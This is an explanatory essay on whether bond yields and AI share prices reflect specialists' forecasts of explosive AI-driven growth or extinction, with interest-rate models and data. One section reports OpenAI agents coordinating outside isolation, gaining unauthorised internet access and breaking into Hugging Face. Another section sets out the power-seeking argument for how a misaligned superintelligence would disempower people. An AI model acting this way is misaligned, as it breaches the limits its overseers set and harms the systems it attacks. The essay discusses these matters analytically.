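# Do financial markets price the risk of rapid AI progress, and do investors know the arguments for it?

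## The arguments for rapid AI progress and what it means for a price to reflect them

Transformative AI is AI that changes living standards on a large and lasting scale, for better or worse. Some specialists, meaning people who build or closely study advanced AI, think it may arrive within years. Some also expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, to follow soon after. If they are right, the economy could grow far faster than it ever has, or everyone could die. Investors lend money to governments for thirty years at a time and buy shares whose value depends on profits decades away. This raises the question of whether the prices they pay reflect the specialists' expectations and, if not, whether investors have rejected the arguments or never come across them.

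### How AI could speed up its own improvement

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* It goes roughly as follows.

1. AI systems take over a growing share of AI research: writing code, running experiments and, eventually, choosing which experiments to run.
2. A company can copy a trained system and run the copies side by side. Once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands.
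3. This workforce finds better algorithms, data and training methods. Developers can put software improvements to use almost at once, with no factory to build first.
4. The improved systems do better research and cost less to run, so the effective workforce grows again and the loop repeats.

Chan and colleagues call the result an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of advances into months or less. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts months or a few years.

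The first step is already under way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The main reply is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, and that some parts of the work will not speed up however many researchers there are. Experiments need computing power, training runs can take three months or more, and people may have to go on doing certain tasks. Economists weigh the growth of the research workforce against the increasing difficulty of the problems with a ratio, r, which is the number of times the effective research workforce doubles when cumulative research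 effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI. At those values, if nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

A single ratio may hide the difficulty, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that it treats enough weak researchers as a substitute for any strong one, as if some number of first-year students could outdo a leading scientist. He splits progress into capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much research a unit of computing power yields on the tasks AI can already do), each with its own return:

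- efficiency return = λη / β
- capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how well parallel research effort adds up. Better AI raises output per unit of computing power at rate η and shrinks the share of human-only tasks at rate μ. σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. The tasks that only people can do limit the gains from efficiency alone, and capability alone spreads a fixed stock of computers thinly over more tasks.

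Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. That figure depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, existing estimates of which differ by a factor of ten, and his model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training require. Careful readers of this literature could reasonably disagree about whether an explosion would occur.

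### Why a superintelligence might disempower people

Fast progress could go well. The case for catastrophe is a separate argument, which *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) lays out in a form close to this:

1. Someone builds an AI system able to overpower humanity if it tried.
2. The system is misaligned, i.e., its final goals differ from those its developers meant it to have.
3. Power and resources help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis, and its best-known advocate is Nick Bostrom.
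4. The system therefore has a reason to take power from people and, since by assumption it can, it does.

The risk does not depend on the system being conscious, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the belief that it does a common misconception. The risk does not depend on a fast takeoff either, although speed increases it. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control.

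Critics mostly attack the third step. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent realise its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, and challenges arguments that infer the second from the first. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the critics have shown that the thesis lacks support but have not refuted it, and nobody has produced a satisfactory formal argument for the general claim. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

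In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode makes it harder to dismiss the worry that AI agents will act outside their instructions, but it falls far short of showing that a superintelligence would turn on people in general.

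### How public the arguments are

Anyone who follows business news in 2026 could have come across both arguments. Fortune (2026) covered Anthropic's report the day after it appeared in June, when the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, but Anthropic had written that the world should have the option to slow or pause, and that Anthropic expected to do so if its rivals verifiably did the same.

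In September, the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported for Semafor in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and he called for companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both endorsed the call, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. The paper by Chan and colleagues followed, with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark among its authors. It names human extinction as the extreme case of lost control. Olson (2026)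 covered it in the Business section of Axios on 28 September, in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

By the end of November investors could trade Anthropic's shares. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Reuters figures that Parekh (2026) cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Some traders evidently follow what Amodei writes, but we can't tell from one morning's price move whether they were thinking about extinction or only about the company's prospects.

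Publicity is weak evidence that investors know the arguments. Headlines report that famous people are worried but leave out the reasoning behind the worry. Much of the data needed to judge the likelihood of an intelligence explosion also exists only inside AI companies, as Chan and colleagues note.

### Bonds, yields and real interest rates

A bond is a loan investors can trade. The borrower, often a government, promises fixed payments on fixed dates. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and collecting those payments. Price and yield move in opposite directions. If a bond promises $100 in a year and costs $95, its yield is about 5.3%. If the price drops to $90, the yield rises to about 11%.

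Lenders care about purchasing power. Someone who earns 5% in a year when prices rise 3% can buy about 2% more at the end of the year, and that 2% is the real interest rate. Nobody knows the real rate on an ordinary bond in advance, because nobody knows future inflation. The US Treasury also sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with inflation, and their yield is a real interest rate that anyone can look up. This yield is an imperfect measure because it also includes some compensation for risk and for the difficulty of trading the bonds.

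Small differences in a long-term interest rate make large differences in a bond's price. A bond that pays $100 in today's purchasing power in thirty years costs about $62 at a real rate of 1.6% a year, and about $26 at 4.6%. An investor who expects everyone to be dead or far richer by then has little reason to pay even $26, which is why long-term bonds matter to the debate about AI.

### What a price can and cannot reveal

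Under the efficient-market hypothesis, in the loose form that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use, the price of a security incorporates all public information about it, so nobody should expect to make money systematically by trading. Prices come to incorporate this information because traders act on it out of self-interest. A trader who learns that a bond is overpriced keeps selling it until the price falls to what she thinks it is worth. Prices can still be wrong under the hypothesis, as long as nobody can tell from public information whether they are too high or too low.

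It is hard to test whether prices reflect the arguments for rapid AI progress. Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that calling a price wrong requires a theory of the right price, so every test of the market is also a test of that theory. If real interest rates seem too low given specialists' AI forecasts, investors may have missed something, or the theory connecting AI to interest rates may be wrong.

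Chow and colleagues think it is useful to ask how quickly information spreads into prices, and they believe it usually spreads quickly. They mention the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, after which traders seem to have identified the responsible contractor before any definitive information was public. However, that question was about one firm, and an inquiry would soon settle it. Traders get no such feedback on what the world will be like in thirty years, and Chow and colleagues list market efficiency at long horizons as a subject for further research.

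Even in an efficient market, a price gives more weight to the views of people with more money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if transformative AI arrives by some date. Nine people with $100,000 each put the chance at 50%, and one person with $9.1 million puts it at 2%. Their average estimate is about 45%, but if each person stakes money in proportion to their wealth, the price settles near 6 cents, ignoring interest and risk.

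A price also depends on how much a payment is worth in the outcome where it arrives. Economists write the price of an asset as a sum over possible outcomes:

price = Σ (probability × value today of a unit of consumption in that outcome × payment)

The middle term, the stochastic discount factor, weights each outcome by how much an extra dollar would be worth to people in it. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 50% chance that people become ten times richer, and that an extra dollar would then be worth a tenth as much to them. The richer outcome gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the ordinary outcome gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A contract that pays a dollar only in the richer outcome therefore sells for 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, of the price of a contract that pays a dollar in either outcome, even though every trader puts the chance at 50%. A contract that pays only if humanity is extinct is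 worth nothing, however likely extinction is.

Inferring a probability directly from AI share prices can also overstate how likely investors think rapid progress is. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that investors pay extra for AI stocks because the stocks partly insure them against losing their livelihoods to AI, and that the risk of extinction partly offsets this premium.

### Three explanations of a calm price

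Suppose that, after all these corrections, prices still look much as they would if transformative AI were far off. There are three possible explanations. Investors may not know the arguments, or may have seen only the headlines. They may know the arguments but find them unconvincing, for example because they think bottlenecks will hold back progress. Or they may accept the arguments but be unable to profit from them, for example because a bet against bonds pays off only if other investors come to agree while the trader is still solvent and alive.

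Each explanation implies different investor behavior. Unaware investors would change their forecasts on learning the arguments, and prices should follow. Unconvinced investors would change their forecasts little after hearing the same arguments. Investors who cannot profit would already give high probabilities of rapid AI progress if asked, but their portfolios would not reflect them. All three kinds of investor surely exist, so the practical question is how much money each group controls.

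A belief gap is the difference between the probabilities that specialists and investors give to the same outcome. An information gap is the part of that difference that would close if investors learned the specialists' arguments and evidence. As a hypothetical example, if specialists give an outcome 20% and investors give it 4%, the belief gap is 16 percentage points. If investors would move to 9% after studying the arguments and evidence, the information gap is 5 points, and the other 11 are disagreement that would remain.

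That disagreement does not necessarily mean investors are mistaken. People who find the arguments compelling are more likely to become specialists, and investors may know things about supply chains or past technology booms that specialists do not. Investors could therefore know everything specialists know and still hold very different beliefs.

### How the question entered public debate

The idea that machines might design better machines goes back at least to Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician I. J. Good in 1966. The link to finance is more recent. By early 2023 Christiano, the researcher who warned of losing control in September 2026, had written publicly about a bet against 30-year government bonds.

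In a January 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates, whether it brought explosive growth or extinction. They also argued that those rates were low. This suggested either that transformative AI was probably decades away, or that the market was inefficient and investors could make a lot of money from the mispricing. Chow and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation. The second could be true because investors have never considered the arguments, or because those who believe them cannot trade on them.

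## What long-term real interest rates imply about expected AI growth and extinction

The case for high interest rates does not depend on anything peculiar to AI. It follows from how people choose between spending and saving, and economists had the formula long before anyone applied it to superintelligence. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of their essay, start from a relation that can be written like this:

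r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

The letters have nothing to do with those in the models of AI research above. They stand for the following:

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, i.e., how much less people value consumption merely because it comes a year later.
- δ is the yearly risk of extinction.
- g is the expected growth rate of consumption per person.
- γ is people's aversion to uneven consumption. With γ = 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. With γ = 2, they value it a quarter as much.
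- σ² is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a household is deciding whether to spend one more dollar today or lend it for a year, with all amounts adjusted for inflation.

1. Spending the dollar buys a little more consumption today. Economists commonly assume that the value of this extra consumption falls as the household's consumption C₀ rises, in proportion to C₀^(−γ).
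2. Lending the dollar brings in e^r dollars next year. The household discounts them by e^(−ρ) because it is impatient, and by e^(−δ) because it may not be alive to spend them. Each dollar will then be worth C₁^(−γ). Nobody knows next year's consumption C₁ in advance, so the household uses the average, E[C₁^(−γ)].
3. If lending were the better choice, households would lend more and the interest rate would drop. If spending were better, too few would lend and the rate would climb. It settles where the two choices are equally good: 1 = e^(r − ρ − δ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)].
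4. Suppose the growth rate follows a bell curve with mean g and variance σ². The average in step 3 then equals e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²).
5. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the formula.

Chow and colleagues fold extinction risk into impatience and use different letters, but the relation is the same.

When people expect growth to make them much richer, they want to borrow and spend some of that wealth now. Every loan needs a lender, so the real interest rate rises until enough people are willing to wait. Extinction risk also raises the rate, because people save less if they may not be alive to spend their savings, and borrowers then have to offer a higher rate to attract lenders.

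In the formula, savings keep their full value if humanity survives, and the household weights that value by the chance of survival. Someone who thinks humanity is probably doomed therefore still has a reason to save, but a weaker one. If the extinction risk δ is 1% a year, or about 26% over thirty years, the household saves somewhat less and the interest rate is one percentage point higher at every maturity.

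Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates. An extra dollar is worth more in a bad year than in a good one, so people who don't know which is coming save a little more as a precaution. The effect is usually small. With γ = 1 and a standard deviation of growth of two percentage points, it lowers the rate by 0.02 percentage points. But it is much larger when the possible futures include both slow and explosive growth.

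The formula also assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to the people who buy bonds. If the gains go to other people, or AI creates new goods that keep an extra dollar valuable, rates could stay flat or fall.

### An even chance of explosive growth

In their essay, Chow and colleagues illustrate the formula by assuming that everyone foresees growth with certainty. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The real rates in their data never exceeded 5%.

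Doubt shrinks the effect considerably. Suppose investors expect growth of 2% for twenty years and then see a 50% chance that it jumps to 30% and stays there. For a bond that pays $100 in thirty years, the prices work out as follows (author's arithmetic, with continuous compounding):

- If growth were sure to stay at 2%, people would end up 1.8 times as rich as today. The bond would cost $40.66, which is a yield of 3%.
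- If growth were sure to jump, people would end up 30 times as rich. The bond would cost $2.47, which is a yield of 12.3%.
- At even odds the bond costs the average of the two prices, $21.56, and the yield is about 5.1%.

An even chance of growth fifteen times faster than normal thus raises the thirty-year rate by only about 2.1 points.

According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg 2026), Halperin's simpler rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth should add roughly one point to real rates. This is the formula with γ = 1 and no uncertainty. When technology executives talk about growth of 5%, 10% or more, Halperin thinks they are describing a world with real rates near 10%.

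The rule works when investors are confident about future growth, but gives too high a rate when they are unsure. In the example, expected growth averages 6.7% a year over the thirty years, so the rule would put the real rate at 7.7%. The true rate is lower because the bond is worth most if growth stays slow, and its price mainly reflects that possibility. Putting the mean and variance into the full formula gives 4.4%, which is also wrong, because the formula assumes a bell curve and the example has two outcomes that are far apart. Finding the right rate for beliefs like these requires averaging the prices directly, as above.

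### The most that an extreme outcome can add to a yield

The bond's payment would still be worth something to its holder after ten years of 30% growth, but it would be worth nothing after an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or abundance so great that money no longer matters. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) points out that the stochastic discount factor could be zero in either case. Finance theory usually excludes this possibility because it would let investors acquire a claim to money in some future states for free.

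Their observation leads to a ceiling on how far beliefs about extreme outcomes can move a yield. Let p be the probability of an extreme outcome within h years, and let P be the price of a bond paying $1 in h years if everyone knew that no such outcome would occur. Investors who believe in p will pay only (1 − p)P, since with probability p the payment is worthless. The yield is −ln(price)/h, so it rises by

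−ln(1 − p)/h

A probability p of any outcome cannot add more than this, because the value of a payment cannot be negative. The calculation assumes no change in what investors expect if the outcome does not occur.

The table gives the largest increase in yield, in percentage points, for several probabilities (author's arithmetic).

| Chance of an extreme outcome before the bond pays | 5-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
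|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 2.11 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 5.75 | 2.88 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 13.86 | 6.93 | 2.31 |

Even a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years adds at most 0.35 percentage points to the thirty-year yield. A change that small is easy to miss, since the ten-year US real rate rose by more than seven times as much between March and December 2022. An investor who was alone in believing the 10% figure would think a thirty-year bond about 10% too expensive, which is a small mispricing for a bet that would take decades to pay off.

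Investors' beliefs about the near future should be much easier to detect in interest rates than their beliefs about the distant future. If investors put a 10% chance on an extreme outcome within ten years, the ten-year yield would rise by about one percentage point, but the thirty-year yield would rise by only a third of a point. If all the risk fell between years twenty and thirty, the ten-year yield would not change.

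Comparing maturities therefore reveals more than the thirty-year yield alone. In the explosive-growth example, the twenty-year rate stays at 3% while the thirty-year rate rises to 5.1%. Together they imply a rate of about 9.3% for lending between years twenty and thirty, which would be hard to overlook. These figures are for bonds that make a single payment at the end. They are approximate for TIPS, which also pay interest along the way.

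### Whether real rates follow expected growth

Chow and colleagues tested the standard formula by checking whether real rates have been higher when people expected faster growth. The main difficulty is measuring the real rate. Most earlier researchers took the yield on an ordinary bond and subtracted an inflation forecast extrapolated from past inflation. In September 2023 this method would have given a forecast of 3.7% for the year ahead, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point is as large as many of the movements that researchers want to explain.

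Chow and colleagues measured the real rate in two other ways. First, they used yields on inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Brazil. Second, they subtracted ten-year inflation forecasts from ordinary ten-year bond yields, using a Consensus Economics survey of professional forecasters that covers 89 countries over about thirty years. They adjusted both measures for the risk of government default, using the price of insurance against it. The survey also supplied ten-year forecasts of growth in GDP and consumption.

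They put most weight on changes over time, because errors in measuring the level of a country's real rate partly cancel out in the changes. The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose, on average, for each one-point rise in expected growth.

| Change measured over | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds less expected inflation, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds less expected inflation, consumption growth |
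|---|---|---|---|---|
| One survey to the next | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

All twelve estimates are positive, and eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level. The samples range from 183 observations, for five-year changes in inflation-linked yields, to 1,945. The average estimate is 0.53, about half of what Halperin's rule of thumb implies. This corresponds to a γ of roughly 0.5 in the formula, which would reduce the effect of the 50% chance of explosive growth from 2.1 points to 1.6. The effect of extinction risk doesn't depend on γ, so it would stay the same.

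Expected growth explains little of the movement in real rates. Even in the best-fitting of these comparisons, it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Chow and colleagues accept that much else moves real rates, but think that a change as large as explosive growth would drown out the rest. That is plausible, though it stretches the data a long way. They dropped cases in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a point between one survey and the next, and explosive growth would mean a change of 28 points. (They report that keeping those cases leaves the signs the same and most of the results significant.)

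Chow and colleagues also compared real rates with the growth that followed. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates were associated with faster growth over the next ten years, and the pattern held over fifteen and twenty years where data existed. As they acknowledge, the charts contain fewer independent observations than they appear to, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together. The American series starts in 1999 and the data end in 2022, so the twenty-year comparison can use only four American starting years.

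None of this establishes that expected growth causes higher rates. A slowdown in population growth, for instance, could reduce both GDP growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues planned to test causation using announcements of new patents as surprise good news about growth, but they had not finished the test in the 2023 version of their paper.

Several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relation between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi attribute the contrast to those studies' use of shorter-term rates, different measures of inflation, or both. Maturity matters because the relation can reverse in the short run. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, growth usually slows, so high rates and low growth appear together. Over a decade, prices and wages have time to adjust, so expected growth should matter more.

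Chow and colleagues have since revised the paper, most recently in June 2026, so its estimates may now differ from those in the table. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June version still finds that medium-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth and where growth later turns out to be faster. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly secure for ordinary changes in growth, but its size is less certain.

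### Whether people save less when they expect to die

There is much less evidence on extinction. In their essay, Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on real rates and existential risk, and nobody has a reliable record of how that risk has changed over time.

The closest evidence is about how individuals save and invest when they expect longer or shorter lives. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another experiment there, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and the participants invested more in farming and livestock. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues report that, in American survey data, people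 who are pessimistic about their own survival save less.

These findings support the first step of the argument, that people save less when they expect to die sooner. They do not show what happens to interest rates when everyone's risk of death rises together. They could also understate how much extinction risk reduces saving, because a person with Huntington's can still leave money to their children, and extinction would remove that reason to save.

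The closest thing to a test on whole populations comes from the Cold War. A few studies found that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, and there was some evidence across 19 rich countries in the 1980s that national saving was lower where people feared it more. Chow and colleagues consider this research severely limited for their purpose. A nuclear war would also leave many survivors who need savings, so fear of one can make people who expect to survive save more, which pushes rates down.

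The prediction about extinction therefore rests mainly on theory. The theory needs fewer assumptions for extinction than for growth, because people cannot use money after they die, whatever the value of γ.

### Real rates from 2021 to 2026

Real rates were very low just before the current wave of AI. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. At that yield, a buyer pays about £337 for a single inflation-adjusted payment of £100 fifty years later. In March 2022 the US thirty-year real rate was still below zero, and the ten-year rate was below −1%.

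Both US rates had reached 1.6% by the end of 2022, according to an essay Chow and colleagues published a few weeks later. They considered this low, and it was low compared with the predictions for explosive growth.

Roytburg reported that real rates had risen three to four percentage points between 2021 and September 2026. If that refers to the ten-year rate, which was a little below −1% in 2021, the rate is now around 2% to 3%. Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026) describes consensus forecasts and a Federal Reserve model that both suggest the real rate will probably stay above its old lows.

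Long-term real interest rates have risen, as one would expect if investors were taking advanced AI more seriously, but the timing fits badly. The ten-year real rate rose by more than 2.5 percentage points between March and the end of 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to bring down inflation. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that November. On these figures, the ten-year rate rose by between 0.5 and 1.5 points in the years when AI became widely discussed.

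### Why rates rose

Halperin attributes part of the rise to AI itself. The companies that run the largest data centers spend around 2% of US GDP a year on data centers and other investment. They compete with everyone else for savings, which pushes interest rates up. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, made a similar argument in 2026, adding that households may save less if they expect AI to raise their wages. The current Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will reduce inflation and so allow lower rates.

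A rise in interest rates caused by data-center construction is weak evidence about whether bond investors expect transformative AI. A company will build a data center if it expects enough customers over the next several years, and its lenders need only expect repayment. Neither has to believe that consumption will grow by 30% a year or that AI endangers anyone.

Government debt is the most familiar rival explanation, since governments that run large deficits also compete for savings. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether government debt, AI or monetary policy explains the rise in the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Yields have risen much more, but they also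 include the temporary effects of central bank policy and compensation for risk.

Christensen and Rudebusch used four models that estimate the natural rate each day from bond prices. They listed dates on which investors learned something about deficits, AI or monetary policy, and added up the changes in the estimates over the three days around each date. Fiscal news accounts for about 20% of the rise in the natural rate, and they think this is probably an overestimate because they were generous in choosing fiscal events. The estimates fell slightly around Federal Reserve meetings, and fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around releases of new AI models. Christensen and Rudebusch conclude that the rise is a puzzle.

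Their result counts against the idea that a few pieces of AI news persuaded investors to demand higher rates. It is weaker evidence against gradual persuasion, because investors may come to worry about deficits or superintelligence over months of reading and conversation, and those changes would mostly fall outside the three-day windows. Christensen and Rudebusch also note that their sample is short, that some events may be misclassified and that their estimates are imprecise.

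Monetary policy could affect long-term real interest rates largely independently of news on particular days. Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, argues that people base their long-run expectations on the inflation they have lived through, and fail to foresee that inflation and short-term real rates will later reverse. In this account, long-term real rates move about as much as short-term ones, and real rates can drift for years without any change in the natural rate or in beliefs about AI.

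US government bonds may also have become less attractive. Investors have traditionally accepted a lower return on them because they are safe and easy to sell. Thiagarajan, Im and colleagues (2026) at the asset manager State Street argue in *Structural rise in real interest rates* that this advantage is eroding. If they are right, yields would have risen even if nobody had changed their expectations about future growth or survival.

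Christensen and Rudebusch point to demographic trends that still seem to be holding real rates down, which makes the rise harder to explain. These trends could also be offsetting some effect of AI, so AI's effect on rates could be smaller or larger than the observed rise.

### How much probability the level of rates leaves room for

To estimate a probability from a yield, one has to assume what the yield would have been without AI. At the end of 2022, the ten- and thirty-year real rates were both 1.6%. If both would otherwise have been 1%, and the remaining 0.6 points came entirely from the fear or hope of an extreme outcome, investors would have put the chance of such an outcome at about 6% within ten years and 16% within thirty. If both rates would otherwise have been zero, the figures become 15% and 38% (author's arithmetic).

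Changing the assumed no-AI rate by one point moves the thirty-year probability by more than 20 percentage points, and economists can hardly claim to know that rate to within a point. With 2% growth and the values of ρ and γ used above, the formula gives a no-AI rate of 3%, nearly twice the actual rate. It fits the British bond's yield of −2.4% even less well. If people are at all impatient and expect any growth, only enormous uncertainty could produce a rate that low, so something outside the formula was holding the yield down.

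In their essay, Chow and colleagues wrote that interest rates showed markets decisively rejecting the shortest timelines, of zero to ten years. They also wrote that markets did not expect a high probability of explosive growth or elevated existential risk for at least thirty to fifty years. The numbers support the first claim much better than the second. If investors had put even odds on an extreme outcome within a decade, the ten-year rate could have been almost seven percentage points higher. The same odds over thirty years would have added at most 2.3 points, and an error in the estimated no-AI rate, combined with a few of the other influences on yields, could mask an increase of that size.

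The first claim still holds up reasonably well in 2026. In a March interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Rates may be low even for a much smaller boom. From the mid-1990s, US output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7% before. Klein (2026) argues in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that, judging by that episode, real rates are lower today than they should be if AI is about to bring another sustained rise in productivity.

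If investors as a whole now put a 25% chance on an extreme outcome within ten years, that could account for 2.9 points of the ten-year real rate, which is roughly all of it. The rate without AI would then have to be close to zero. This is arithmetically possible, since the rate was below zero in early 2022, but it would mean that the other causes of the rise since then had contributed almost nothing on balance, even though most of the rise came before many people had tried ChatGPT. A 5% chance is much harder to rule out, because it would add only about half a point, which nobody could distinguish from the many other influences on rates.

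## Models in which advanced AI leaves interest rates flat or lowers them

Interest rates can show what investors expect from AI only if those expectations push rates up. Several economists have described ways such expectations could leave rates unchanged or lower them, partly to explain why Andrews and Farboodi found that Treasury yields fell around the releases of new AI models. If any of these effects is strong enough, real rates could stay low even if investors agreed with much of what specialists say.

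### Who gains from AI and who buys bonds

The formula for real rates uses a single growth rate, as if everyone's consumption grew at the same rate. Caleb Maresca of New York University dropped that assumption in a 2026 paper (abstract reprinted in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution). In Maresca's baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from stocks over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. The effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

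Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds may miss out on those gains, and their wages may fall. If they expect to be poorer, they value an extra dollar in the future more, so they save more and accept a lower interest rate.

A made-up example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose wage earners initially account for 60% of consumption and buy all the bonds, and business owners account for the other 40%. For ten years, total consumption grows by 11% a year while the wage earners' consumption shrinks by 1% a year, so the owners' consumption grows roughly sixfold. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and no uncertainty, the wage earners will lend at a real rate of zero. Applying the formula to total consumption would give 12% (author's arithmetic).

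At a rate near zero, the owners, who expect to become six times richer within a decade, should want to borrow heavily and spend the money now, which would push the rate back up. For the rate to stay low, something has to stop them, such as borrowing limits or a serious risk that their AI investments will fail. An equity premium above 20% suggests that the obstacle would have to be large, since anyone who could borrow at the safe rate to buy stocks would expect to earn more than 20% a year on the borrowed money.

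Worry about jobs could lower interest rates even if average wages don't fall. The bond investor PIMCO suggests that households at risk of losing work to AI may save more as a precaution and put the money in safe assets. PIMCO contrasts this with the technology boom of the late 1990s, when income gains were widespread.

### Why a race to own AI would raise rates

Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. The paper models identical households that can hold either bonds or capital, meaning productive assets such as factories and computers. In the model, when transformative AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. The wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and households with more capital get a larger share.

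The parameter λ sets how much a household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth. With λ = 0, every household gets the same share. With λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor, and higher values favor the rich more. The model uses two sets of forecasts for when AI arrives, one from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting website Metaculus. The table gives real interest rates in the first year, before AI has arrived.

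| Wealth advantage | One-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Proportional (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Strong (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The first row shows the effect of expected growth alone, which appears mainly in the thirty-year rate. The race for AI labor raises the one-year rate as well, because only capital brings a share of that labor. Nobody would hold a bond unless it paid enough to make up for the missing share. Roughly,

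bond rate = return on capital + p × λ × (value of future AI wages ÷ capital)

where p is the chance that AI arrives in the coming year. Every household saves more to get ahead of the others, but since they all do the same, nobody's share grows. Maresca compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

The size of the effect is hard to take literally because households in the model initially save around 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca calls extreme. He suggests that limits on borrowing, differing beliefs or gradual automation would produce more plausible behavior.

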